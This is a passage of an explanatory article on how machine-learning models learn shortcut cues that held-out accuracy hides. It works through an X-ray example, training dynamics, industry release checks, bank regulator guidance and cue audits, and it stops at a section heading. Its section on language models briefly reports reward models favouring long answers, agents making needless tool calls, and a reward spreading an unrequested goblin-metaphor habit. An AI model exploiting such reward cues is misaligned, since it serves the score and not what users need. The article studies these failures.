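# Testing machine-learning models before release for learned shortcuts that held-out accuracy hides

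## What a learned shortcut is and why held-out accuracy can hide it

A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules that a programmer writes. To build one that reads chest X-rays for pneumonia, developers collect images that doctors have already diagnosed, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the diagnoses. A lookup table could match those diagnoses too, so the developers keep some of the images, usually a random portion, out of training and then count how often the finished model is right about them. This is called a held-out test, or in-distribution test, and its result, held-out accuracy, is the usual evidence that a model works.

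*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a held-out test as a guarantee only about average performance on future data from the training distribution, meaning data from the same sources, gathered in the same way and in the same proportions. The guarantee no longer applies after a distribution shift, when the model is used on data with a different make-up, such as data from another hospital or decade. Accuracy may still hold up, depending on which features of the input the model learned to use.

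Some of those features are cues, which correlate with the right answer in the training data but are not what the task is about, like the grass under a cow or a mark that one scanner leaves on its films. A learned shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a cue, so it works only while that correlation holds. A conflict case is an example in which the cue points to the wrong answer, such as a cow on a beach, while an agreeing case is one in which it points to the right answer, such as a cow on grass.

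In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network, as a toy example, to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same placement, but no better than random guessing when the shapes were elsewhere. At least three rules fit the training pictures: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by location. The network had learned to use location. Nothing in the training pictures favours shape over the other rules, although most people would choose it.

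Researchers often use several names for this problem interchangeably. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) distinguish them in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. A spurious correlation is a statistical link in the data between the answer and a feature irrelevant to the task. It becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it. A confounder, in causal research, is a common cause. For example, a bird's anatomy makes it a waterbird and also leads it to live near water, so water in the background correlates with the label "waterbird".

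The link between waterbirds and water backgrounds exists in the world, so even faithful sampling would reproduce it. Other links come from the sampling, for instance if only the waterbird photographs happen to carry a photographer's signature. Steinmann and colleagues add that whether a link is spurious depends on the task. If the aim were to classify birds by habitat, the background would be the proper evidence and plumage would be the spurious cue.

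### Overfitting, random error and drift

A model overfits when it learns accidents of its particular training examples. It then does well on those examples and badly on new ones from the same source. A held-out test exposes overfitting because the accidents do not recur in the held-out images. But the random split that makes the test fair also leaves a shortcut cue equally strong in the training and held-out images, so the test can miss a model that relies on it.

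Random errors fall on agreeing and conflict cases alike. For example, a model may miss a faint pneumonia on a blurred film whatever mark the scanner left. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper on robots that act on verbal instructions, separates these errors from shortcut errors by counting how often the robot follows a misleading visual cue. Its out-of-distribution tests pair a cue that accompanied one task in training with the instruction for another. The shortcut rate is the share of these episodes in which the robot attempts the task that the cue suggests. A robot that fumbles the right object adds to the failures but not to the shortcut rate. This measure doesn't help when there are only two possible answers, as in diagnosing pneumonia, because every wrong answer on a conflict case is also the one the cue suggests. The evidence then has to come from comparing conflict cases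 with agreeing cases.

Drift is a change in the world after release, such as a new scanner or a new strain of disease, and it can damage even a model that has no shortcut. A shortcut is already in the model before release. The two are easy to confuse after a failure because drift is often what stops the shortcut's cue from predicting the right answer. For example, if a model relies on a cue from a hospital's scanners, its accuracy may collapse when the hospital replaces them, but a test before release could have found that reliance.

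### Two models with the same score

Suppose developers test two pneumonia classifiers on 1,000 held-out X-rays. In 900 of them, a scanner mark agrees with the diagnosis, perhaps because the ward that treats most of the pneumonia patients has its own machine. In the other 100, the mark indicates the wrong diagnosis. Model F bases its predictions on the lungs, while Model M often relies on the mark.

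| | Model F | Model M |
|---|---|---|
| 900 agreeing cases | 810 right (90%) | 864 right (96%) |
| 100 conflict cases | 90 right (90%) | 36 right (36%) |
| All 1,000 held-out cases | 900 right (90%) | 900 right (90%) |
| New hospital, half the cases in conflict | 90% | 66% |

The bottom rows follow from one formula. If q is the share of agreeing cases, then

accuracy = q × (accuracy on agreeing cases) + (1 − q) × (accuracy on conflict cases).

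This gives M an accuracy of 0.9 × 96 + 0.1 × 36 = 90 per cent at the first hospital. At a hospital where the mark is no better than chance, q is 0.5 and M's accuracy drops to 48 + 18 = 66 per cent. In general, M's accuracy in per cent is 36 + 60q, so it falls six points each time q falls by 0.1. q has no effect on F's overall accuracy because F's two accuracies are equal.

M's accuracy also rises with q. At a q of 0.95, M would score 93% and F still 90%, so a team that chose by held-out accuracy would release M. A cue of that strength is realistic. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) used three standard image benchmarks whose training data all have a correlation of 0.95 between cue and label. They also note that a shortcut may stay hidden when the validation data share the correlation.

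The difference between the two accuracies measures how far a model relies on the cue. Suppose a model goes by the mark in a share r of cases and reads the lungs in the rest, with accuracy p. On agreeing cases the mark is always right, so the model's accuracy is r + (1 − r)p. On conflict cases the mark is always wrong, so its accuracy is (1 − r)p. The difference is r. For M it is 96 − 36 = 60 points, so M behaves like a model that goes by the mark in 60% of cases and reads the lungs with 90% accuracy in the other 40% (0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36). On this account, M can read lungs exactly as well as F but usually relies on the mark instead.

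Real networks combine evidence within each case instead of switching between rules, so r is a summary, not a description of the mechanism. The measure also assumes that the two groups of images are otherwise equally hard. If the conflict cases came mostly from a portable scanner used for the sickest patients, part of the gap would be due to harder images, not the mark.

Developers often have only the overall score to compare with accuracy on agreeing cases, and this comparison makes the reliance look much smaller than it is. In the hospital example, accuracy on agreeing cases minus overall accuracy equals (1 − q) times the full difference, so the measured gap shrinks as conflict cases become rarer. For M, the gap is 96 − 90 = 6 points, a tenth of the true 60. *SpurLens* (2025), a method for finding cues in language models that also read images, derives the same relation for cases with and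 without the cue from the law of total probability.

### Underspecification

F and M could come out of the same training procedure. D'Amour and colleagues call a procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally good held-out performance, and the trouble begins when those models behave differently elsewhere. A procedure that judges models by held-out accuracy alone has no grounds for picking F over M, so which of them it returns depends on arbitrary choices, down to the random numbers that start the training. (Their experiments, in which they varied exactly such choices, belong with the comparison of equally accurate models.)

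They distinguish underspecification from a conflict between the training data and the intended use. Their example of such a conflict is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink reflected a doctor's judgment, which may have included information absent from the photograph, so the most accurate model for that dataset had to use it. Any competent training run would produce the same defect. Under underspecification, a sound model with an equally good score exists, but the training procedure may not find it.

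The distinction affects the remedy. If F is among the candidates, retraining and choosing more carefully can help, whereas the ink calls for different data. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, define an "underspecification gap" as the difference between the information a dataset provides and what the task requires. If all the bird photographs show birds in nature, the missing information is that "bird" refers to the animal, not the trees. They conclude that, without further assumptions, in-distribution performance cannot identify the model that will work outside that distribution.

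### When the cue never fails in the available data

If the mark agrees with the diagnosis in every image the developers own, q is 1 and the second term of the formula is zero. F then scores 90% and M scores 96%, so M looks like the better reader. A model that was right 96% of the time with or without the mark would get the same held-out score as M. The held-out scores include no case in which the mark was wrong, so developers cannot use them to tell which of the two models relies on it. Accuracy on conflict cases could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and no analysis of these scores can narrow that range.

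In *SpurBreast*, a dataset of real breast MRI scans, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) arranged the training and validation data so that every image with a tumour came from a scanner with one magnetic field strength (1.5 tesla) and every image without one came from a stronger scanner (3 tesla). Two standard networks reached 99% accuracy on the validation images, but 52% and 55% on images from 150 randomly chosen patients, where field strength no longer predicted whether there was a tumour. Networks trained on a small random sample without the planted link scored 77% and 79%. Ten repetitions with different patients gave similar results. Nobody could tell the two scanners' images apart by eye, so looking carefully at them would not have revealed the problem.

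The obstacle is logical, so a larger sample of the same kind does not remove it. *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) proves, for data with two features, that no single rule beats chance on every dataset in two families. In the first family, the first feature is the real evidence and the second is a cue whose link to the label can reverse, so only predicting from the first feature beats chance on every dataset. In the second family, the features swap roles. Someone therefore has to specify which feature is the cue.

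Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, reach a similar view from the philosophy of science. A reliability check compares predictions with outcomes, so even a perfect result doesn't establish whether the model reaches those outcomes in the same way the phenomenon produces them. They accept that a faithful explanation can correctly identify which features a model uses. Such an explanation would be very useful for the X-ray classifier, since it might reveal the mark, but the judgment that a diagnosis shouldn't depend on the mark would still have to come from outside the model.

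Developers can tell whether a model relies on the cue or the evidence by testing it on cases where the two indicate different labels. They can look for such cases at another hospital, or make them by erasing the mark from some images and adding it to others. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) modified three benchmarks so that the cue predicted the label perfectly, then used unlabelled data from the target setting to supply such cases. The usual training remedies were designed for weaker correlations, and the paper treats them as methods that should fail on these benchmarks.

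### Why training favours easy cues

Some cues are easier for a network to pick up than others, even when each agrees perfectly with the label. In the breast-scan study, test accuracy stayed at about 70% when Won and colleagues tied the tumour label to patients' ethnicity or menopausal status instead of field strength.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call this ease "availability" and distinguish it from "predictivity", which is how reliably a feature indicates the label. They generated artificial data with two features and varied both properties. When the features were equally predictive, networks relied on the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they relied on the more available feature even if it was less predictive. For example, a feature that was 85% predictive could displace one that was 90% predictive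 if its signal was 64 times stronger. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer was enough to produce it, and extra depth increased it. A scanner mark is presumably very available because it always has the same shape and appears in the same corner, while pneumonia is faint and varies from patient to patient.

Models learn shortcuts partly because the training objective scores their answers and not how they reach them. Once a cue gets most examples right, few errors remain to push the model towards harder evidence. Geirhos and colleagues note that the most common objective for classifiers encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. What happens early in training matters too. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) describes a test with coloured digits, where colour matched the label in 90%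 of images, as the scanner mark does. It attributes the early bias towards colour to colour's role as the source of most of the variation in the raw images. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports that networks often failed on conflict cases if texture had been highly predictive early in training. Blurring the images did not reliably help while texture still predicted the label. Weakening the link between texture and label did, but later training on shortcut-rich data could quickly undo the benefit.

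Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a quantitative account. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels, with a total cost of

(bits to describe the rule) + N × (extra bits per example because the rule predicts imperfectly),

where N is the number of training examples. A simple cue-based rule has a small first term and a larger second one. With little data it is the cheaper option, and the more complex, accurate rule takes over only when N exceeds the difference in complexity divided by the saving per example. The group trained networks on coloured digits with datasets of many sizes and recorded when each network's main reliance moved from one feature to another. Predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

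The same theory gives two reasons to doubt that more data cures shortcuts. First, if the cue is always right in training, the cue-based rule incurs no penalty per example, so no amount of the same data forces a switch. Second, if a complicated cue adds predictive power beyond the real evidence, a large dataset makes it worth learning. Marty and colleagues observed this second effect with watermarks that differed from one source to another. Networks relied on the digits when the dataset was of intermediate size, but switched to the watermarks when it was large. The evidence comes from small, partly artificial image tasks, and Marty and colleagues acknowledge that real features overlap more than their candidate rules do.

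### The same logic in language models

In language-model training, a reward often takes the place of a label. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that score highly. Anything that usually accompanies a good answer can become a cue, and length is the clearest example. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier research which found that people prefer the longer answer in 56 to 63% of pairs in open datasets, and that reward models amplify this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and reward.

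Wang and colleagues measured the result with RM-Bench, a test designed to include conflict cases. Each correct and incorrect answer appears in three styles, which are short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Their reward model chose the correct answer in 87.6% of pairs when that answer had the richer style, in 70.6% when the styles matched, and in 42.4% when the incorrect answer had the richer style. This is the same pattern as M's, with a gap of 45 points between the first and last conditions. They then trained a new model on the same pairs, weighted differently. It scored 73.6%, 69.1% and 56.6%, a gap of 17 points. Averaged over the three conditions, the old model scored 66.9% and the new one 66.4%, so the two would have looked almost the same on overall accuracy.

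Learned shortcuts can affect a model's actions as well as its text. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes language-model agents that learned through rewards when to call a search engine or run code. During training, an irrelevant marker accompanied factual questions, where searching is useful. When the marker later appeared beside mathematics problems, unnecessary searches rose by 19.9 points on one test set and 39.2 on another. The reverse experiment, which paired a code-related marker with the mathematics problems, had almost no effect in three of its four comparisons and produced a rise of 3.8 points in the other, despite the same imbalance in the data. The agents had steadily improved at factual questions but hardly at all at mathematics, which suggests that agents pick up a cue on tasks where they are actually learning from rewards.

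A reward meant for one setting can also spread a habit to others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing use of goblins and gremlins in metaphors to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, that reward scored answers with creature words above answers to the same problem without them. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, but mentions also rose in training samples that did not ask for the personality. No drop in an evaluation score revealed the habit. The company began to investigate after users complained that the model sounded oddly overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few goblin mentions asked to add the word to the list of verbal tics to check.

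## What industry teams check before release

OpenAI began looking into its models' goblin habit only after users had complained. Companies that build machine learning into products usually have several earlier chances to notice a habit a model has picked up by accident. The stages have different names at different companies but follow roughly the same order. A team checks the data, tests the model offline (on stored data, before it serves anyone), has a person review the results, tries the model on a small share of live cases, and monitors it after release. Suppose the hospital's developers take Model M, which often relies on the scanner mark, through all five stages.

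### Where each stage could catch Model M

Data checks are mostly automatic. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017), a checklist by Google engineers, advises teams to write down what valid data look like, for example that an adult's height should be between one and ten feet. *It Comes in Notebooks* (Shome, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes an engineer whose tests halted the pipeline when data fell below a quality threshold, so that no faulty figure could reach a business report. Checks like these find missing values, wrong units and corrupted files. M's training data pass because the hospital's X-rays have none of these faults, and every film is genuine and comes with the right diagnosis.

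Breck and colleagues ask teams to confirm that every input feature is beneficial, for instance by retraining the model without it and seeing whether accuracy falls. A shortcut can pass this check. Suppose a model that diagnoses disease from lung scans also received the scanner's identity as a separate input, and that identity agreed with the diagnosis in 95% of cases. If the model were three points more accurate than one that read only the lungs, the scanner's identity would count as beneficial. The check measures how useful a feature is on data like the training data, where the shortcut still works.

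Teams next run offline tests. The basic one is the held-out test, on which M and F both score 90%. Breck and colleagues recommend adding limits for slices, which are subgroups of the test data, such as one country or one type of user, that the team scores separately. Their examples are an error below 5% on a slice and a change of less than 1% from the previous model. M gets 64% of conflict cases wrong, so it would fail even a far looser limit if those cases formed a slice. But teams choose slices by properties they already consider important, so they wouldn't make one for a scanner mark unless they already suspected it. Tests on newer data have a similar weakness, because M will still score about 90% on new films if the ward keeps its scanner.

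A person then decides whether the model moves on. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, found that engineers made this decision by hand even where retraining was automatic. Reviewers can catch shortcuts that the held-out test misses if they look beyond the scores. For example, a reviewer who asks where the pneumonia films came from could learn within minutes that the pneumonia ward has its own machine. Reading the code can also reveal faults that scores miss. One engineer described a bug in which someone had swapped two variables in the code that modified the training data. Training accuracy was high, and a curious colleague found the bug by reading the code. The engineer thought nothing else would have exposed it.

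In a live trial, the model either handles a small share of real cases or runs on real cases without anyone acting on its answers (a shadow run). At M's own hospital, the live films carry the same mark, and it agrees with the diagnosis as often as before, so only a trial at another site would show the fall to 66%, and only once doctors there had confirmed the diagnoses. Confirmation can take a while. An engineer at a small finance company told Shankar and colleagues that feedback was always at least two weeks late and sometimes never arrived.

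Monitoring covers what happens after release. If the hospital replaces its scanners, M's accuracy drops. Four of the engineers in the same study named a large gap between offline and live accuracy as a typical symptom of a bug. But by the time such a gap appears, doctors have already been using M's answers. Alerts are also easy to miss. One engineer ignored most of them and guessed that 90% needed no immediate action. Some teams can hardly monitor at all. A practitioner in Shome and colleagues' study could not store sensitive client data and had to rely on weaker signals, such as complaints and other user feedback.

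M could therefore pass all five stages at its own hospital even if the team followed every step. The mark is easiest to notice during the data checks and the review, but in both, someone has to ask how the films were collected.

### What teams report doing

Practitioners tend to trust live results more than offline ones. Shankar and colleagues recruited 18 machine-learning engineers in 2021 and 2022, each responsible for a model in production, at companies ranging from fewer than 100 employees to more than 1,000. Ten described releasing models in stages, and ten, not all the same people, described adding live failures to their validation data so that they could test the next model on them. At one small company, every failed prediction went into a queue that three people reviewed each week, and analysts then collected more examples of the same kind. This is a good way to gather conflict cases,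 but users have to encounter each kind first. Another engineer grouped validation examples by the model's errors before release and built a separate test set for each weak group.

Several of these engineers had encountered a related problem called data leakage, in which a model trains on information it will not have in use. Teams typically discovered it after release, from a run of wrong predictions, because engineers found it tedious to anticipate every form it could take. A scanner mark may be harder to catch. Leaked information is missing once the model is released, so the model fails at once, but the mark is still on the films, so a model that relies on it keeps working until something changes.

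In more recent interviews, held between December 2024 and March 2025, Shome and colleagues spoke to 13 practitioners based in Europe about turning experimental code into products. These practitioners, too, held that nothing replaces validation in production. Two of them tested models before release on samples that shifted week by week, to imitate the drift they saw in live data. One of the two also started with a few popular regions, then moved to a whole country and eventually a continent. A third built test sets by policy level, claimed amount and disease to find insurance claims that the model handled badly. Expanding from region to region is probably the most likely of these practices to expose a shortcut, because a scanner or a local form is more likely to differ between places than between consecutive weeks.

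"Two of 13" is not a reliable rate, because both groups of researchers recruited through their own networks and public calls, and both asked about building and running systems in general. An engineer who does test for shortcuts might have had no reason to mention it.

### What the written tests cover

Checklists and test code provide evidence that doesn't depend on what people recall in interviews. Google's checklist has 28 tests, seven each for data, models, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for automating it. Its final score is the lowest of the four group totals, so good monitoring can't make up for neglected data tests. Breck and colleagues went through the list with 36 Google teams. No test was in place at more than 80% of them, but for most tests, at least half the teams earned some credit.

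None of the 28 tests is aimed at shortcuts. Shortcuts come up only in the discussion of teams that worked purely with images or sound and thought many of the data tests did not apply to them. Breck and colleagues answer that looking through the raw data, or measuring which parts of an input influence the model, can reveal "unrealistically consistent background effects correlated with the training target". The scanner mark fits this description, but a team earns no points for looking for one. Breck and colleagues also write that new code for a learning algorithm should produce good predictions for the expected reasons, and they suggest ways to test this, but the checklist has no equivalent test for what a model has learned from its data.

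In *Understanding Machine Learning Testing in Practice*, Cannavale, Pontillo and colleagues examined the test code itself. They searched 398 active open-source projects that train their own models and found 2,018 relevant test files in 146 of them. They then used a language model to sort the files into 15 kinds of test. Developers relied mostly on smoke tests, which check little more than that the program runs, and on rule-based checks, which compare an output with a reference or a fixed rule. Metamorphic tests, which change an input in a way that should have a known effect on the answer, were rare. They include invariance tests, one of the main tools for finding shortcuts, which check that the answer stays the same after a change that shouldn't affect it, such as brightening a photograph.

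None of the 15 categories is specifically for shortcuts, so the study could not have separately counted any shortcut tests developers had written. The sorting was also rough. The language model and the researchers chose the same category for only 17 of 35 files, although the researchers judged the model's other labels reasonable because one file often mixes several kinds of test. Testing in open-source projects may differ from a medical supplier's internal validation. Developers can also check for shortcuts in a short experiment that they never save as a test file.

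In a survey begun in August 2025, Cannavale and colleagues also asked 100 practitioners why advanced techniques and specialised tools are so little used. The main reasons were the cost of integrating them and their poor fit with how developers already work. *Testing Machine Learning Systems in Industry* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2022) had found a similar preference for familiar methods, based on 87 survey responses and interviews with seven senior practitioners at well-known IT companies. Practitioners judged test results mainly by metrics, supplemented by their own experience. M's metric would be 90%, so a team would catch its shortcut only if someone knew from experience to check for scanner marks.

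### What practitioners do when a shortcut is in front of them

*Faulty or Ready?* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2023) comes close to testing this directly. The researchers gave 18 practitioners a model to judge and built suspicious cues into the example. In the scenario, a company wants to help blind people recognise the rooms they are in. An intern has trained a classifier on photographs of kitchens, bedrooms and other rooms from the web, and has since left. The participants had to decide whether the company could release the classifier. They saw its accuracy, a table of which rooms it confused with which, and some sample images.

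The researchers had simulated two problems. First, some objects appeared with particular labels in a pattern that would change in use. For example, every living room in the training images had a television and no other room did. Second, the training images were polished and high-resolution, while users would be taking ordinary photographs at home. The researchers told participants where the training images came from and who would be taking the new ones, so participants had enough information to notice the mismatch.

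Only two participants, both very experienced, raised the model's robustness to such natural shifts. Among those with moderate or extensive experience in computer vision, 75% discussed searching for hidden failures only after the interviewer prompted them. Most started from the errors the model was visibly making. Yet 17 of the 18 discussed the features the model had learned, and some suspected shortcuts, such as using a sink to recognise a living room. Only three tested a suspicion by finding or altering images so that they contained only the suspected feature, or everything except it. The others typically changed the data or the model and checked whether accuracy improved.

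Most of these practitioners knew that a model can rely on the wrong feature, but few checked for it. One reason was that they stopped looking once accuracy was high. "If something hits 99.9% accuracy, I don't look at the saliency maps anymore," one said, referring to images that highlight the pixels behind a decision. This is risky because a model can reach high accuracy by using the wrong feature. The breast-scan networks of Won and colleagues, for example, scored 99% on validation images by relying on the scanner's field strength.

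A few participants had a better argument for ignoring features. They would first test the model on new images representative of real use, and if the error rate stayed low, they would accept whatever features it relied on. This makes sense because if the mark agrees with the diagnosis as often in use as in the test, M's 90% is a fair forecast of its performance. But Balayn and colleagues point out that privacy rules or contracts can prevent a team from collecting representative data. Even if a team can collect it, the data represents only current use, and the scanners may change next year.

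The study's numbers may not reflect what happens on real projects. Participants had about an hour, a single invented case and no access to the training code. Towards the end, the interviewers showed examples of methods for explaining a model's decisions, which may have led some of the 17 to talk about features. On the other hand, participants had no deadline or manager waiting for a release, so real models could easily get less scrutiny.

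None of these studies measures how often companies test for shortcuts or how many shortcuts such tests have stopped. Balayn and colleagues provide the most direct figures, but these describe what people said they would do with someone else's image classifier. There is even less evidence on large language models. Shankar and colleagues finished recruiting in 2022, before most companies had put such models into products, and none of the later studies examines how the leading developers check them.

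### What US bank regulators ask for

On April 17, 2026, three US bank regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which covers model validation. The Federal Reserve's designation for it is SR 26-2, and it replaces SR 11-7 from 2011. Several of its terms describe checks that could find a learned shortcut, although the guidance does not mention shortcuts.

A lender might at first offer its mobile app only to existing customers, who rarely default, and later open it to everyone. A risk model trained on the early loans may learn that people who apply through the app are safe borrowers. This was true of the early applicants because the app was limited to existing customers.

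To check conceptual soundness, validators assess how the developers designed the model, including their assumptions, choice of data and tests. Where theory offers little help, the regulators suggest measuring what the model relies on or comparing it with other models. At this stage, someone could ask why using an app should make a person more likely to repay. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what actually happened. The model would do well in this analysis on the early loans, because app users did repay, but the result would not show why the model was right. The reliability checks that Oh and Jin discuss have the same limitation.

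Out-of-time testing evaluates a model on data from a later period than its training data. It would expose the lender's shortcut if the later period included loans made after the app opened to everyone, and miss it otherwise. Loans also take months or years to default, so outcomes are often not yet available for the most informative period. The regulators list this test as one that developers may run and leave the choice to the bank.

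The fourth term, effective challenge, means critical analysis by experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have the standing to get it changed. The regulators want this throughout a model's life, from development to monitoring, and in most cases they expect validation before first use. If a bank urgently needs to use a model sooner, they advise it to tell those affected about the model's limitations and to consider controls such as restricted use or closer monitoring.

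The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, and to smaller banks only if they depend heavily on complex models or do unusual business.

It also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own), which the regulators call novel and rapidly evolving. A neural network that scores loan applications is therefore in scope, but a language model that summarises them for a loan officer is not. The bank has to work out suitable controls for the language model itself. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued on the same day, says the regulators plan to ask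 for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The bulletin also withdraws the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

### Who should do the looking

The clearest argument for an independent validator is that a developer who has spent months on a model wants to release it. The Federal Reserve and other regulators list the differing incentives of development and validation groups among the conflicts of interest that a bank should manage. Outsiders also ask questions that insiders have stopped asking. One Google team told Breck and colleagues that its speech system could not be biased because it only received "vectors of numbers". When the interviewers asked whether the team had checked how well the system worked for speakers of African American Vernacular English, the team agreed that this was worth pursuing. Another team realised during its interview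 that it had no way to tell if its worldwide service was failing in a single country.

The people who collected or handle the data are usually the ones who know enough to suspect a particular cue. The hospital's staff know that the pneumonia ward has a separate machine, but an outside validator who has only the films does not. Regulators acknowledge a similar problem with models that banks buy, because vendors may not share the code, data or methods behind them. Knowledge also gets lost when work passes between groups. In one case that Shome and colleagues report, developers deliberately left the operations team out of their decisions to save time. A changed database query then introduced silent errors that could have cost close to millions of euros.

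The room-recognition study is also relevant to this dispute, because its participants were in effect outside reviewers. They had not built the intern's model and had no stake in its release, yet most of the experienced ones did not look for hidden failures until someone prompted them. The approach that worked in the Google interviews combined an outsider who had a specific question with an insider who could answer it. The regulators similarly write that the quality of validation depends on its rigour and effectiveness, not on how a bank arranges its departments.

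For the X-ray classifier, this suggests dividing the work. The developers and radiographers would write down how the films were collected and how the pneumonia patients' films differ from the rest apart from disease. Someone else would choose the tests, keep the conflict cases from the developers until the model was finished, and have the authority to delay the release. No study has compared how many shortcuts each arrangement catches, so the argument for this division is based only on the interviews and the incentives involved.

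## Listing suspect cues and auditing the data

Model M can pass an ordinary release process because nobody asks about the scanner mark. To make sure someone asks, the team lists what the model should rely on, what it must ignore and what will vary in use, before looking at any scores. The X-ray classifier should rely on whatever a radiologist would point to in the lungs and ignore the suspect cues the team lists. What will vary includes changes the hospital can foresee, such as new scanners or a second site. The team puts the suspect cues that those changes would disrupt at the top of its list of cues.

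### Building the cue list

A good first question is how the positive and negative examples reached the dataset, because any difference between the two routes can leave a cue that a model can learn. *Label leakage through file headers* (Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi, 2026) describes an extreme case in a public set of mammograms from King Abdulaziz University. No scan that radiologists had rated suspicious had the same pixel dimensions as any they had rated normal. Someone probably exported the two groups separately, though the researchers could not see how the files were made.

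The source of the labels can also introduce misleading cues. If the hospital took its pneumonia labels from one ward's discharge records, pneumonia patients in other wards would be labeled healthy, and that ward's scanner mark would seem to predict pneumonia more reliably than it does.

Metadata and image margins are other sources of suspect cues. The checklist in *MedQA-MM* (2026), a study of shortcuts in medical questions with images, includes diagnoses printed on the image, captions, watermarks that reveal the source, and file names. It pairs each with an action, such as running text-recognition software over the images or removing the file names before giving the images to the model.

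Radiographers and doctors know about habits that aren't recorded in any file. They also have to decide which cues are legitimate. In one mammography collection, Toufah and colleagues could predict cancer fairly well from age alone, but they never rejected a dataset for this, because age and cancer are linked among those patients. Past incidents are another source of suspect cues. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes models that detected a collapsed lung from the chest drain doctors had inserted to treat it.

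For the X-ray classifier, a short list might look like this:

| Suspect cue | Why it may go with pneumonia | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner mark | The pneumonia ward has its own machine | Machine number in the file header |
| Portable scanner | Staff use it for the sickest patients | File header or request form |
| Tubes and drains | Doctors insert them during treatment | Someone has to label a sample of films |
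| Image size and compression | They differ between machines and export steps | File header |
| Date | Pneumonia is seasonal and equipment changes | File header |
| Age | Pneumonia is commoner in old age, so this may be fair evidence | Patient record |

### Cross-tabulating each cue with the label

The audit begins with a table of counts for each recorded cue. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 held-out films show pneumonia, and the mark appears on 450 of those and on 50 of the rest. The mark then agrees with the diagnosis in 900 films, and the other 100 are the conflict cases. If the table contains no conflict cases, the team knows before training a model that its held-out test cannot separate F from M.

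The Chinese Mammography Database shows how much such a table can reveal. A prefix in each patient's identifier shows which of the database's two parts the patient belongs to. In the first part, 563 of 1,107 breasts had a malignant tumour, and in the second, 753 of 765 did. Toufah and colleagues measured how well the prefix predicts cancer by its AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The second part holds 57.2% of the malignant breasts and 2.2% of the benign ones, so the prefix has an AUC of 0.5 + (0.572 − 0.022)/2 = 0.775. The database's creators had documented the two parts, but a dataset that combines them still contains this cue.

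### Ranking the fields of encrypted network traffic

Reading tables one by one is impractical when the input has hundreds of fields, as encrypted network traffic does. Classifiers of such traffic try to tell which app produced it, or whether malware did, without being able to read the contents. They depend heavily on packet headers, which hold addresses and delivery settings. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, built a tool called BiasSeeker that ranks every field by its association with the label, before anyone trains a classifier. The score is adjusted mutual information:

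AMI = (I − E[I]) / (max(H(field), H(label)) − E[I]).

Here, I is how much knowing the field reduces uncertainty about the label, E[I] is the reduction expected by chance, and H is the total uncertainty in the field or the label. The correction for chance matters because a field with many distinct values, such as an address, will match some labels by luck.

Across 19 public datasets, addresses and port numbers ranked near the top for all three tasks tested: classifying virtual private network (VPN) traffic, detecting malware and identifying apps. An expert then has to judge the highest-ranked fields. Wang and colleagues sort them into identifiers that reveal the label because of how the traffic was collected, absolute counters and timestamps that mark a particular session, and low-level settings that reflect the network. For example, the TCP window size, which is how much data a device will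 accept at once, was distributed very differently for the same apps on a fast connection and a poor one (a divergence of 2.36, against 0.06 for packet length).

Wang and colleagues then altered suspect fields on six of the datasets and measured the accuracy of two models, a pre-trained neural network called NetMamba and a decision tree. Randomising addresses and ports lowered both models' accuracy on all six. NetMamba fell from 88.5% to 78.2% on a widely used VPN benchmark, but only from 98.0% to 97.3% on one malware dataset. In their figures, blanking server names raised NetMamba's accuracy on three of the six datasets, although they describe a consistent drop. The ranking is therefore useful for choosing which fields to inspect, but it is a poor guide to how much a given model depends on them. Each score also comes from within a single dataset, so the scores do not show how either model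 would perform on another network.

*Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) examines the same VPN benchmark and also warns that identifiers of individual connections can reveal the correct label. It finds that the shortcuts vary widely between applications, which is a reason to audit each class separately.

### Training a model on the cues alone

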